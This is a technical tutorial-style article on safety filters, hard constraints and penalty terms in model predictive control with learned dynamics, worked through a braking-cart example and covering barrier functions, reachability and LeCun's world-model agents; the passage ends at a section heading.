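# Safety filters and hard constraints in model predictive control with learned dynamics

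## What safety filters and hard constraints are

Safety filters and hard constraints are two methods in control engineering for keeping a machine out of states its designers have ruled out, such as a collision or an overheated reactor. A hard constraint is a condition that every plan accepted by the machine's planner must meet, no matter how much breaking it would improve performance. A safety filter is a separate component between the controller and the machine. It lets an action through if the machine can stay safe afterwards, and otherwise changes or replaces the action. Both methods need a model of the machine to predict what an action will do. Engineers can derive that model from physics, but increasingly they use machine learning to fit some or all of it to data. A model learned this way may be wrong in conditions where there was little data.

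### The planning loop

A cart on a straight track is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A wall stands 10 m from the start, and the brakes can slow the cart by at most 2 m/s². The *state* is the set of numbers that describe the system now, here the cart's position p and speed v. The *action* is whatever the controller can set, here the acceleration a, which cannot go below −2. A *dynamics model* is a rule that predicts the next state from the current state and action. If the controller chooses an action twice a second, the cart's model is

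next p = p + 0.5v + 0.125a
next v = v + 0.5a

until the cart comes to rest. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in the tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the general form as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where x is the state, u the action and k counts the time steps. The term w collects disturbances from outside, and in the analysis of learned models it also takes in the model's own error.

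The problem also includes a *cost*, which is a number the controller tries to make small, and *constraints*, which are conditions on states or actions, usually written as g(x, u) ≤ 0. For the cart, the cost could be the distance to a loading point at 9 m, added up over time, so arriving sooner lowers it. The wall gives the constraint p − 10 ≤ 0.

*Model predictive control* (MPC) puts these together in a loop. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used it since the 1980s. For the cart, one pass goes as follows:

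1. Sensors measure the position and speed.
2. The planner takes a candidate sequence of actions over a short horizon, say six actions covering three seconds, and runs the model forward to predict the states that would follow.
3. It adds up the cost of the predicted states and actions, and checks them against the constraints.
4. It searches for the cheapest sequence that meets the constraints.
5. The cart carries out the first action only. Half a second later the loop starts again from a fresh measurement.

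Discarding five of the six planned actions lets the controller use new measurements to correct its predictions. If the rails are wet and the cart has slowed less than the model predicted, the next plan starts from the true speed. The correction can still come too late, because after some mistakes no good action is left.

### Allowed states and safe states

Suppose the cart is at 6 m and moving at 5 m/s. It has not touched the wall, so it satisfies the constraint. But stopping from speed v with braking at 2 m/s² takes v²/4 metres, which is 6.25 m here, and only 4 m of track remain. Even with the brakes fully on, the cart hits the wall one second later at 3 m/s.

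The *allowed set* contains the states that satisfy the constraints at this moment. For the cart, these are the states with p ≤ 10. The *safe set* contains the states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system in the allowed set forever. For a cart moving towards the wall, these are the states with p + v²/4 ≤ 10. At 6 m, the cart can stop in time from 4 m/s but not from 5 m/s. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) uses the example of a car on a bend. Steering at the wrong angle for a fraction of a second leaves the car on the road, but it may no longer be able to avoid sliding off.

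A computer cannot check infinitely many future steps one by one, so engineers use *control invariance*. A set is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some available action leads to another state in it. If such a set lies wholly inside the allowed set, the controller can stay safe indefinitely by keeping each next state in the set. More than one set can meet this definition. For example, the states in which the cart is at rest short of the wall form one, because a cart at rest can stay at rest. This set is safe but useless, because a cart confined to it never moves. Hsu and colleagues remark that finding some safe set is rarely difficult, but finding one large enough to be useful is harder. Simple algebra gives the largest safe set for the cart, but most machines have no such formula.

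### Where the safety rule can sit

A designer who wants to keep the cart from hitting the wall can put that rule in the planner's cost function, in its constraints, or in a component that runs after the controller.

A rule in the cost is a *guardrail cost*, an added term that penalizes unwanted predicted states. The planner takes in the sensor readings, predicts the outcome of each candidate plan, and adds the guardrail cost to the task cost. It then sends the first action of the plan with the lowest total cost directly to the motor and brakes. A plan that overruns the wall by 20 cm incurs a penalty, but the planner can still choose it if its task cost is low enough. How low depends on the weight the designer gave the penalty.

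With a hard constraint, the components are connected the same way, but the planner works differently. It rejects any plan that crosses the wall, however well that plan scores on the objective. As a result, the planner may find no permitted plan at all, as it would at 6 m and 5 m/s. Checking only the predicted positions also ignores everything beyond the horizon, so designers commonly require the last predicted state to lie in a known safe set. Under the right assumptions, this guarantees *recursive feasibility*, meaning that a planner with a permitted plan now will have one at every later step.

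A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine. Both the controller and the filter receive sensor data. The controller sends its desired action to the filter, and only the filter sends commands to the machine. Wabersich and colleagues point out that the desired action can come from a hand-designed controller, a learned one or a human driver, because the filter needs to know only the action and the state. Hsu and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor that judges the proposed action, an intervention scheme that alters it, and a *fallback controller*, a trusted controller that can keep the machine safe when the filter rejects the proposal.

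The cart is at 5 m, moving at 4 m/s, and needs 4 m to stop. It is in the safe set, since 5 + 4 = 9. The controller proposes to hold the speed, which in half a second would bring the cart to 7 m at 4 m/s. That state is outside the safe set, since 7 + 4 = 11, so the monitor rejects the proposal. One kind of filter then hands over to the fallback controller, which brakes at the full 2 m/s². Another kind makes the smallest sufficient change, which according to the model is to brake at about 0.94 m/s². Either way the cart stays safe, provided the brakes perform as the model predicts.

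Separating the filter from the controller also lets designers handle safety and task performance independently. Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter, one that blocks only actions that would take the system out of the largest safe set, can be designed without knowledge of the task. The controller can then be designed without regard to safety and still reach the best performance that safety permits. Hsu and colleagues add that such a filter cannot be computed in practice for most robots of interest. Real filters use smaller safe sets, so they block some harmless actions. The resulting loss of performance is called *conservatism*.

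Constraints enforced in the same place can carry guarantees of different strength. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes hard constraints, which hold at every step, probabilistic constraints, which hold with at least a stated probability, and soft constraints, which the design only encourages, for instance through a penalty. Designers often combine these types. Limits on actions are typically hard because actuators have physical limits, such as a brake's maximum force, while limits on states may be soft.

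### Models learned from data

Every check so far has used the model. Wabersich and colleagues count deriving, identifying and verifying an accurate model among the most time-consuming parts of designing a safety-critical controller, and they see cheap sensors and computing power as what led researchers to use data. Physics alone is also sometimes not enough to determine the model. Brunke and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up a load with an unknown mass distribution. A common compromise is to add a learned correction to a known model. For the cart, the known model would come from Newton's laws, and the effect of wet rails on the brakes would be learned from recorded runs.

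Three types of learned model recur in this field:

- A *Gaussian process* predicts a mean and a variance for each query, with the variance normally growing away from the data. Standard fitting takes time that rises with the cube of the number of data points.
- A *neural ensemble* is a group of neural networks trained on the same task, whose disagreement serves as an estimate of uncertainty.
- A *latent world model* compresses images or other rich observations into an internal description, the *latent state*, and predicts how that description will change.

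An uncertainty estimate depends on the model's assumptions. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate this with a car on bumpy ground, where the height of the terrain follows a cosine curve and the measurements leave a gap. A model with matching periodic functions predicted the terrain reliably across the gap. A Gaussian process with well-tuned settings correctly gave higher uncertainty there. With the wrong functions or settings, the predictions were biased and could also be overconfident, in which case a planner that relies on them may not slow the car down when it should.

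Physical limits are harder to enforce with latent world models. The cart's wall limits one number in the state, the cart's position, but a latent state may contain no number that corresponds to position. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) notes that predictions in latent space "do not directly establish whether a robot will satisfy physical constraints", and its system adds separate models that translate predicted latent states back into motion. The problem has become pressing because planning in latent space is now common. According to *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), early latent world models served mainly to train a controller on imagined experience, while later systems such as TD-MPC plan with the model during operation. A recent example, *LeWorldModel* (2026), learns from raw pixels and then uses MPC to find actions that lead from an image of the present to an image of the goal.

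### Agents that plan with a world model

The same loop appears in proposals for AI systems far more general than a robot arm. Its best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. A dynamics model makes the same kind of prediction for a narrower system.

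The slides of that lecture, LeCun's *World Models* (2026), contrast two ways to build an agent. One maps a state directly to an action, which is how LeCun characterises agents built on language models. The other searches for actions whose predicted consequences accomplish a task. In the second, a perception module turns observations into an abstract representation of the state. The world model predicts the next representation from the current one and an imagined action, and repeats this for each action in the sequence. A task cost measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. Guardrail costs apply to the predicted states along the way, and in LeCun's words "guardrail objectives implement safety constraints". The agent searches for an action sequence that makes the sum of these costs low.

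An earlier set of slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), describes the guardrails as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and the multi-step scheme as "identical to Model Predictive Control". The search may use gradients, graph search or other methods. The model can include an extra variable for what it cannot predict, and the agent can then plan for the average case or the worst. Planning runs at several levels, with guardrails at each. In LeCun's example of a trip from a New York office to Paris, the upper level sets reaching the airport as a subgoal, and the lower level plans how to get down to the street and find a taxi. Both sets of slides advise researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, in favour of MPC. LeCun would still use it when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome, to adjust the world model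 or the critic, a module that estimates future cost.

In terms of the cart example, the diagrams put safety in the cost function and show no separate filter between the planner and the world. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* describes agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails", and control engineers use "subject to" to introduce a constraint. The company's intended uses include industrial process control, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare. In healthcare, the state might describe a patient and the action a dose, and someone would have to specify the equivalent of the cart example's wall.

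### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of work support different conclusions about these methods. A theorem can establish that a cart starting from any state in the safe set never passes the wall, provided the brakes deliver 2 m/s² or the model's error stays below a stated bound. It cannot establish that these assumptions hold. Statistical methods use held-out data instead of the bound to guarantee a low failure rate, provided future use resembles the data. Work on computation shows which safe sets a computer can find and how fast the amount of computation grows with the number of state variables.

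Controlled experiments show how often a particular planner or filter fails under chosen conditions, including ones that break the theorems' assumptions. A failure can disprove a claim of safety, but successes apply only to the conditions tested. Operating records from aircraft and cars include faults that no experimenter thought of, such as a failed sensor or a driver who misreads the system, but they seldom show what would have happened without the filter.

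## What is proved for constrained planning with a correct model

Suppose the model is exact, so the next measured state always matches the prediction. Control theorists have proved that once a planner with hard constraints finds a permitted plan, it will have one at every later step, provided each plan meets a condition on how it ends. Without that condition, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead can still drive the cart into the wall.

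### The planning problem in symbols

At every step the planner solves an optimisation problem over the next N actions. In notation close to that of Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, a graduate textbook, the problem is to choose u(0), …, u(N−1) so as to

minimise ℓ(x(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(x(N−1), u(N−1)) + V(x(N))

subject to

x(0) = the state measured now
x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) for k = 0, …, N−1
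g(x(k), u(k)) ≤ 0 for k = 0, …, N−1
x(N) lies in X_f

The planner adds up a *stage cost* ℓ, such as the cart's distance from the loading point, over the steps of the plan. The *terminal cost* V of the last predicted state represents the stage costs after the horizon. The dynamics determine each state from the previous state and action, so the planner chooses only the actions. The function g expresses limits on states and actions, which for the cart are p − 10 ≤ 0 and −2 − a ≤ 0. It can also limit how fast an action changes if the state includes the previous action. The last condition requires the plan to end in a *terminal set* X_f.

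The states from which at least one action sequence meets all these conditions form the *feasible set*. Planning doesn't require an explicit description of this set, because the planner solves the problem only for the machine's current state. Dynamic programming instead works out the best action for every state in advance, which Rawlings and colleagues consider impractical for constrained problems unless the state has few components.

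### Why a plan needs a safe ending

Suppose there is no terminal set and the cart is at 2 m, moving at 6 m/s. The wall is 8 m away and stopping takes 6²/4 = 9 m, so a crash is certain. A planner with a one-second horizon cannot detect this, because coasting for a second would bring the cart only to 8 m, which is allowed. A two-second plan can also be allowed, because full braking brings the cart to exactly 10 m, still moving at 2 m/s. No three-second plan is allowed, because even full braking would stop the cart at 11 m.

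The short horizon also makes the crash worse. Suppose the one-second planner coasts for the first half-second. The cart is then at 5 m, moving at 6 m/s, and the planner still has a permitted plan, which is to brake fully and reach 10 m at the end of its horizon. After half a second of braking, the cart is at 7.75 m, moving at 5 m/s, and no permitted plan remains. It hits the wall at 4 m/s. Braking from the start would have cut the impact speed to 2 m/s.

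The same planner can also take the cart out of the safe set. From 2 m at 5 m/s, the cart can stop with 1.75 m to spare. The planner may still let it coast, because that plan ends at 7 m, within the 10 m limit. After half a second of coasting, the cart needs 6.25 m to stop and has 5.5 m left.

A terminal set prevents this if it lies inside the allowed set and is control-invariant. The simplest choice for the cart is the set of states at rest, at or before the wall. With six half-second actions, the planner then accepts only plans that stop the cart within three seconds. Braking at 2 m/s² for three seconds removes only 6 m/s, so no plan is feasible from a higher speed, even with the wall a kilometre away. The larger terminal set p + v²/4 ≤ 10 removes that limit, but the designer has to know the formula. A longer horizon can also make more states feasible. Rawlings and colleagues prove that,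 with a control-invariant terminal set, the feasible set for N steps contains the one for N − 1.

Designers sometimes want to avoid requiring the final state to lie in the terminal set X_f, because this constraint can make the search much harder. Rawlings and colleagues present a theorem for designs that instead multiply the terminal cost by a large factor. The best plan then still ends in X_f from a restricted set of starting states, and a larger factor widens that set. They call the restriction an implicit terminal constraint.

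### The proof that a permitted plan always exists

The usual reference for the argument is a survey that David Mayne wrote with three co-authors, Scokaert, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), *Constrained model predictive control*. It needs one assumption besides the exact model. For every state x in the terminal set there must be a known action κ(x), within the action limits, that keeps the next state in the terminal set. For a cart at rest, κ is zero acceleration. The proof then goes as follows:

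1. At the present step the planner has a permitted plan u(0), …, u(N−1). Its predicted states are x(0), …, x(N), and the last one lies in X_f.
2. The machine carries out u(0). Because the model is exact, the new state is x(1).
3. Take the old plan, delete the action already carried out, and append the terminal controller's action. The candidate for the new step is u(1), …, u(N−1), κ(x(N)).
4. Check the constraints. The states x(1) to x(N−1) and the actions u(1) to u(N−1) met them in the old plan. The state x(N) lies in X_f, hence in the allowed set. The appended action is within its limits and leads to another state in X_f.
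5. The candidate is therefore a permitted plan for the new step, and the same argument applies at every step after it.

For example, suppose the cart starts at 1 m, moving at 4 m/s. One permitted plan is to coast for two steps and then brake fully for four. The cart passes through 3, 5, 6.75, 8 and 8.75 m and stops at 9 m, the loading point. After the first step the cart is at 3 m. The shifted plan is to coast for one step, brake fully for four and then stand still, which also leaves the cart at rest at 9 m.

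The candidate only has to exist. If the planner finds a better permitted plan, it can use that one, and the argument applies again from there. This matters because, for most nonlinear systems, no solver can be relied on to find the best plan. Rawlings and colleagues describe a scheme that does not need the best plan. The planner starts from the shifted plan, improves it for as long as time allows, and falls back on it if the search finds nothing better. The constraints hold throughout, provided the planner had a permitted plan at the start and adopts a new one only after checking that it is permitted.

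A cart parked at 2 m forever meets every constraint but never reaches the loading point. To guarantee progress, the proof also assumes that inside X_f the terminal action lowers the terminal cost V by at least the stage cost of that step. The cost of the best plan then falls at every step by at least that step's stage cost. In the example, the distances to the loading point add up to 21.5 for the first plan and 13.5 for the shifted one. The difference is 8, the distance at the first step. If the stage cost is zero only at the target and grows away from it, the state must converge to the target.

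Step 2 requires an exact model. If the cart arrives somewhere other than x(1), the rest of the old plan starts from the wrong place and may no longer satisfy the constraints. Rawlings and colleagues warn that disturbances, model error or state estimation error may destroy recursive feasibility.

### A planner used as a filter

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) turns this kind of planner into a safety filter by replacing its cost and keeping its constraints and terminal set. The new cost is the distance between the action the controller proposes and the first action of the filter's plan, with no term for the task. If a permitted plan can begin with the proposed action, the filter passes that action unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest action that can begin a permitted plan. The rest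 of the plan is a backup that the machine follows only if it has to.

The cart is again at 5 m and moving at 4 m/s, and its controller proposes to hold that speed. The filter searches for a plan that starts with an acceleration as close to zero as possible and still ends at rest before the wall. The resulting plan brakes at about 0.94 m/s² first and then brakes fully. The formula v²/4 gave the same answer earlier, but here the filter needs only the model and a terminal set that is easy to specify.

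Wabersich and Zeilinger require less of the terminal set than the proof above. A known terminal controller must keep the machine within the constraints forever once it enters the set, but the machine may leave the set along the way. Appending an action to the old plan can then fail, and a full-length plan may not exist at the next step. If there is no plan of N steps, their algorithm looks for one of N − 1, which must exist because the remainder of the last valid plan is one. It shortens the horizon again at each step that yields no new full-length plan. When nothing remains of the old plan, the machine is in the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over. The machine can also follow the remainder of the old plan if the solver runs out of time. Wabersich's doctoral dissertation on these filters (2021) therefore describes a safe backup control law that is always available.

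In a simulation by Wabersich and colleagues, the length of a predictive filter's horizon strongly affected how much it changed the desired control signal. The filter had to keep an upright pendulum within 0.3 radians of vertical using at most 3 newton-metres of torque, while the desired signal switched between full torque in each direction for six seconds. With a horizon of 20 steps of 0.05 seconds, the predictive filter changed this signal less than any other practical filter in the comparison, which included a barrier-function filter and one built on a precomputed safe set. With a horizon of two steps, it changed the signal the most. The predictive filter needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than the other practical filters. A shorter horizon reduces this computation, but it also shrinks the set of states from which the filter can find a backup plan.

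An idealised filter given all the future desired inputs in advance did far better than any of them. It overrode the signal only during about the first two seconds. The usual predictive filter cannot do this, because it minimises only the present change, without access to the inputs the controller will propose next.

### The race-car test

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested the filter on a real 1:28-scale remote-controlled car on a track 0.80 m wide (*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*). The state had six components: two for position, one for heading, two for velocity and one for the rate of turn. The model included the nonlinear tyre forces, which matter when a car corners near the limit of its grip. Cameras tracked the car, and the filter replanned 80 times a second, each time planning 60 steps (0.75 seconds) ahead.

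For the terminal set, which was the hard part, Tearle and colleagues chose a region around steady driving along the centre line and computed it from linear approximations at 21 values of the track's curvature. They then searched for a state and a curvature at which the full nonlinear model would leave the region. None of 1,000 searches from random starting points found one. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that the region is invariant on a bend of constant curvature. The guarantee does not strictly hold where one bend meets the next, because the region shifts. They report that the car handled these shifts in practice.

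In the first experiment, a person drove the car by joystick. For part of a lap the driver steered sensibly, and the filter changed the commands little. When the driver then deliberately failed to turn at corners and swerved towards the wall, the filter changed both steering and throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

In the second experiment, a small neural network learned to imitate an expert controller. In each round of training, the network drives, the expert labels the states the network visits with the right action, and the network retrains on the larger data set. Letting a half-trained network drive would normally risk crashes. In the first round, the network steered to cut corners and the filter intervened repeatedly. A few rounds later, the filter made almost no major interventions, and the network's path was closer to the expert's.

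The test shows that the optimisation can run fast enough for a quick, nonlinear machine with six state components. It does not measure how much safer the filter made the car, since Tearle and colleagues report neither runs without the filter nor counts of boundary violations. They also softened the track boundary and the terminal condition so that the solver would always have an answer, which means the optimisation problem penalised crossing the boundary but did not forbid it.

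### When a penalty is as good as a constraint

Whether softening a constraint changes the machine's behaviour depends on the shape and size of the penalty. In a softened version of the cart example, the wall is a line that the cart can cross. The cart gains 1 for every metre travelled and loses w for every metre beyond the line, so an overrun of s metres changes its total by s − ws. If w is below 1, every further metre increases the total. If w is above 1, the best plan stops at the line, as it would under a hard constraint. If w is 1, crossing the line doesn't change the total.

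With a quadratic penalty, overrunning the line by s metres changes the total by s − ws², which is largest at s = 1/(2w). The cart therefore overruns by 5 cm when w is 10 and by 5 mm when w is 100. No finite weight eliminates the overrun, because close to the line the penalty grows more slowly than the gain.

The *exact-penalty theorem* generalises the linear case. Let z stand for the whole plan, J(z) for its cost and gᵢ(z) ≤ 0 for the constraints, and let z* be the best permitted plan. Under standard conditions each constraint has a *Lagrange multiplier* λᵢ ≥ 0, which measures how fast the best achievable cost falls as that constraint loosens. Now drop the constraints and minimise

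J(z) + w · [max(0, g₁(z)) + max(0, g₂(z)) + …]

Suppose the problem is convex, so that a plan no small change can improve is the best plan overall. If w exceeds every multiplier, this penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. The proof uses the fact that, for a convex problem, the multipliers satisfy J(z) + λ₁g₁(z) + λ₂g₂(z) + … ≥ J(z*) for every z. Replacing each gᵢ(z) by max(0, gᵢ(z)), and then each λᵢ by the larger w, cannot reduce the left side. Every plan therefore has a penalised cost of at least J(z*), and a plan that breaks a constraint has a strictly higher one.

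For the cart, moving the line back by a metre would earn exactly 1 more, so the multiplier is 1, which is the threshold found above. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) applied the theory to MPC, which is difficult because the planner solves a new problem at every step, each with its own multipliers.

A textbook example from Rawlings and colleagues shows how much the multipliers can vary with the state. The system is x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), the actions must lie between −1 and 1, the horizon is two steps, and the cost is half the sum of the squared states and actions. Up to x = 5/3, the best first action is within the limit even without the constraint, so the multiplier is zero. From there to x = 3 it is 1.5x − 2.5, which reaches 2. Beyond x = 3 it is 2x − 4, which is 16 at x = 10. If a linear penalty of weight 5 replaced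 the limit, the planner would stay within the limit in every test from x = 3 but exceed it from x = 10.

Changing the task has the same effect. If the cart's operator raises the reward from 1 to 3 per metre, the multiplier rises to 3, and a penalty weight of 2 no longer keeps the cart behind the line. A hard constraint would need no adjustment. Guardrail costs like those in LeCun's diagrams are penalties, so a weight that works for one task may be too small for the next.

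For nonconvex problems, the theorem holds only locally, because it compares z* only with nearby plans. If a prize worth 50 is placed at 12 m, two metres past the line, the multiplier at the line is still 1, because loosening the constraint by a centimetre does not let the cart reach the prize. With w = 2, stopping at the line is still better than any small overrun, but driving on to the prize gains 52 and incurs a penalty of only 4. Keeping the cart from doing so would require w to exceed 26, a threshold that cannot be calculated from the multiplier alone.

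Wills and Heath note in *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* that the penalty may lose its exactness if the linear term is too small. A very large weight is the obvious remedy, but they use an example to show that it can also do harm.

Engineers usually write such penalties with *slack variables*. Each softened constraint becomes gᵢ(z) ≤ ξᵢ with ξᵢ ≥ 0, where ξᵢ is the permitted violation, and the objective penalizes every ξᵢ. Wabersich and colleagues use a quadratic term plus a linear one. The linear term makes the penalty exact, meaning that if a permitted plan exists and the linear weight is large enough, the softened and hard-constrained planners choose the same action. The softened problem also has a solution from any state. At 6 m and 5 m/s, where no plan satisfies the hard constraints, the softened planner brakes fully if the penalty is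 heavy enough.

That equivalence applies to one solution of the problem at a time. After a disturbance pushes the machine out of the feasible set, the slack variables need not shrink to zero over the following steps, and Wabersich and colleagues warn that the machine may never return. Wabersich's dissertation gives a way to ensure that it does, by combining the predictive filter with a control barrier function, which is non-negative on the safe set and limits how fast the machine may approach the set's edge.

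## What is proved for barrier functions, reachability and shields

A predictive safety filter has to find a backup plan every time it runs. Other filters need no search during operation because their designers have already computed which states are safe, found a function that measures how close the machine is to the edge of a safe set, or chosen a single backup manoeuvre. If the model is exact, each approach provably keeps the machine in the allowed set.

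### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

This method gives every state a number, the *safety value*. The calculation begins with a margin l(x), which is non-negative on the allowed set and negative outside it. The cart's margin is its distance to the wall, l = 10 − p. The safety value V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have if it starts from x and takes the best possible actions from then on. The best the cart can do is brake fully, so while it moves towards the wall

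V = 10 − p − v²/4

At 5 m and 4 m/s, V is 1 because the cart can stop 1 m before the wall. At 6 m and 5 m/s, V is −2.25 because even full braking would stop the cart 2.25 m beyond the wall.

Most machines have no such formula. A computer then has to find V from a *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. In the version for discrete time steps that Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, present, the equation is

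V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin after the next step. The maximum is there because the controller can choose the action.

The computer starts with V = l for every state and applies the right-hand side repeatedly, extending the prediction by one step each round. For the cart at 6 m and 5 m/s, with half-second steps, the successive values are 4, 1.75, 0, −1.25, −2 and −2.25, after which the value stops changing. The starting point matters because the equation has other solutions, such as V = −100 everywhere if the margin never falls that low.

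The theorem is that the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose V(x) ≥ 0. The equation makes l(x) at least as large as V(x), so x is an allowed state. It also makes the best next value at least as large as V(x), so some action leads to another state with V ≥ 0. The region is therefore control-invariant and lies inside the allowed set.
2. Take any other control-invariant set inside the allowed set. From each of its states, some sequence of actions keeps the margin non-negative forever. V is the best that any sequence can achieve, so V ≥ 0 there too, and the whole set lies inside the region.

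*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) accordingly describes V as the least conservative certificate available.

Once the computer has stored V, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would produce and looks up that state's value. If the value is non-negative, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise it uses the action whose next state has the highest value. For the cart at 5 m and 4 m/s, that means braking at the full 2 m/s², although 0.94 m/s² would be enough. If the controller keeps pushing towards the edge of the safe set, the commands can *chatter*, switching rapidly between the controller's action and the filter's.

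The theorem applies to the exact V, but a computer normally stores approximate values on a grid of states. Wabersich and colleagues allow for the approximation error by requiring V ≥ ε for a small positive ε. The region where this holds is also control-invariant, since the best action never lowers V. For their pendulum, which has two state variables, they set ε to 0.02, and computing V on a grid of 101 by 201 points took about a minute on a laptop. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so this calculation is infeasible for many machines.

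### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* (CBF) lets a filter intervene gradually. The designer needs a function h that is non-negative on a safe set and negative outside it. This set need not be the largest safe set.

A theorem that Nagumo published in 1942 gives the minimum requirement. If h is smooth and its gradient is not zero at the edge of the set, the machine stays in the set exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point of the edge. A filter could rely on this alone by doing nothing until the machine reaches the edge, but then it would have to act abruptly. Earlier work on barrier functions went to the opposite extreme and required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, call this too restrictive and replace it with

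dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = ch, with a positive rate constant c. Far from the edge h is large, so it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall also approaches zero. The function h is a CBF if some available action meets this condition at every state in the set.

For the cart, the safety value itself can serve as h:

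h = 10 − p − v²/4

Position changes at rate v and speed at rate a, so dh/dt = −v − va/2. The condition −v − va/2 ≥ −ch then becomes, for a moving cart,

a ≤ −2 + 2ch/v

Suppose c = 1 and the cart is at the start of the track, p = 0. At 6 m/s, h is 1 and the acceleration limit is −1.67 m/s², so the filter makes the cart brake at 1.67 m/s² or harder. At 4 m/s, h is 6 and the limit is +1 m/s², so the cart may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². Inside the safe set, h is never negative, so the limit is never below −2 m/s² and the brakes can always meet it. Under the older rule, dh/dt ≥ 0, the cart would have to brake fully whenever it moved.

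The theorem says that any sufficiently regular controller that obeys the condition keeps the machine in the set. With α(h) = ch the reason is simple: h can shrink no faster than exponential decay, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−ct)

and the right-hand side never reaches zero. A cart that starts with h = 1 still has at least 0.37 after one second and 0.14 after two.

At each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem. Given the desired action u_des, it chooses the action u that

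minimises ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

For many machines, the equations of motion are linear in the action, so the condition is also linear in u. The problem is then a *quadratic program*, which computers solve quickly and reliably. The cart has only one action, so the answer is the smaller of the desired acceleration and the limit.

Ames and colleagues used the same kind of program for adaptive cruise control, where a car should hold a set speed and keep its distance from the car in front. Their program treats the distance as a hard constraint and the speed as a soft one, so the car drops below the set speed when it is behind a slower car.

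A CBF filter may change an action that would have kept the next state in the safe set. At 5 m and 4 m/s, with c = 1, it makes the cart brake at 1.5 m/s², although 0.94 m/s² would be enough. In the pendulum simulation by Wabersich and colleagues, the reachability filter reduced chatter and the CBF filter eliminated it, but the CBF filter's safe set was noticeably smaller.

Hsu and colleagues point out that the two methods can be combined, because the safety value V is a valid CBF wherever it is continuously differentiable. The cart example combines them this way. When V requires too much computation, the designer has to find h some other way, and there is no general method for doing so.

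### Action limits, missing actions and time steps

The obvious choice of h for the cart is the distance to the wall, 10 − p. Its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter has nothing to adjust in the condition. Acceleration appears only in the second derivative, so this h has *relative degree* two.

The usual remedy is to build a second function from the first:

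h₁ = dh/dt + c₁h = c₁(10 − p) − v

and to apply the barrier condition to h₁. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) uses such a chain of functions to keep the system in the set where all of them are non-negative. For the cart, this is the set with p ≤ 10 and v ≤ c₁(10 − p).

The construction does not account for braking strength. With c₁ = 1, the set includes a cart at the start of the track moving at 10 m/s, which would need 25 m to stop, and the condition requires braking at 10 m/s². Reducing c₁ to about 0.45 makes the condition achievable everywhere on the track, but it lowers the highest permitted speed at the start to about 4.5 m/s, even though the cart could stop in time from 6.3 m/s.

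Wang and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated car on a race track. The set they built from successive derivatives contained many states outside the largest safe set, because its construction did not account for the car's limits on acceleration and turning.

A *backup CBF* respects such limits. It simulates a known backup controller from the present state and sets h to the smallest margin along the simulated trajectory, including a margin for ending in a small set that the controller can keep safe. Wang and colleagues could not use stopping as the backup because their car had a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s. Their backup controller slows the car almost to that speed and steers it away from the edge of the track. Each simulation covers five seconds.

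The guarantee can also fail when a computer runs the filter, because the theorem assumes continuous control and a computer holds each action for a while. Suppose the cart's filter updates its action every half-second, with c = 4. At 5 m and 4 m/s the limit on acceleration is 0, so the filter lets the cart coast. Half a second later the cart is at 7 m, still moving at 4 m/s, and can no longer stop in time.

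To prevent this, Hsu and colleagues require the rate α(h) to be less than h divided by the time step. For the cart, c must be below 2. But they treat dh/dt as constant during the step, and it can change enough to cause a crash. When the cart is at rest at 9.9 m, for example, dh/dt is zero whatever the acceleration, so the barrier condition permits any action. If the motor then accelerates it at 2 m/s² for half a second, the cart reaches 10.15 m in the model, which is past the wall.

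The discrete-time version of the condition avoids this by restricting the next value of h directly:

h(next state) ≥ β(h(present state))

The function β is increasing, with β(0) = 0. For a half-second step, the counterpart of c = 1 is β(h) = 0.61h. The cart at 9.9 m may then accelerate at no more than 0.28 m/s². The optimisation becomes harder because the action now affects h through the full model. For example, the cart's condition contains a², and for nonlinear machines the problem is generally nonconvex.

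### Shields computed from a finite model

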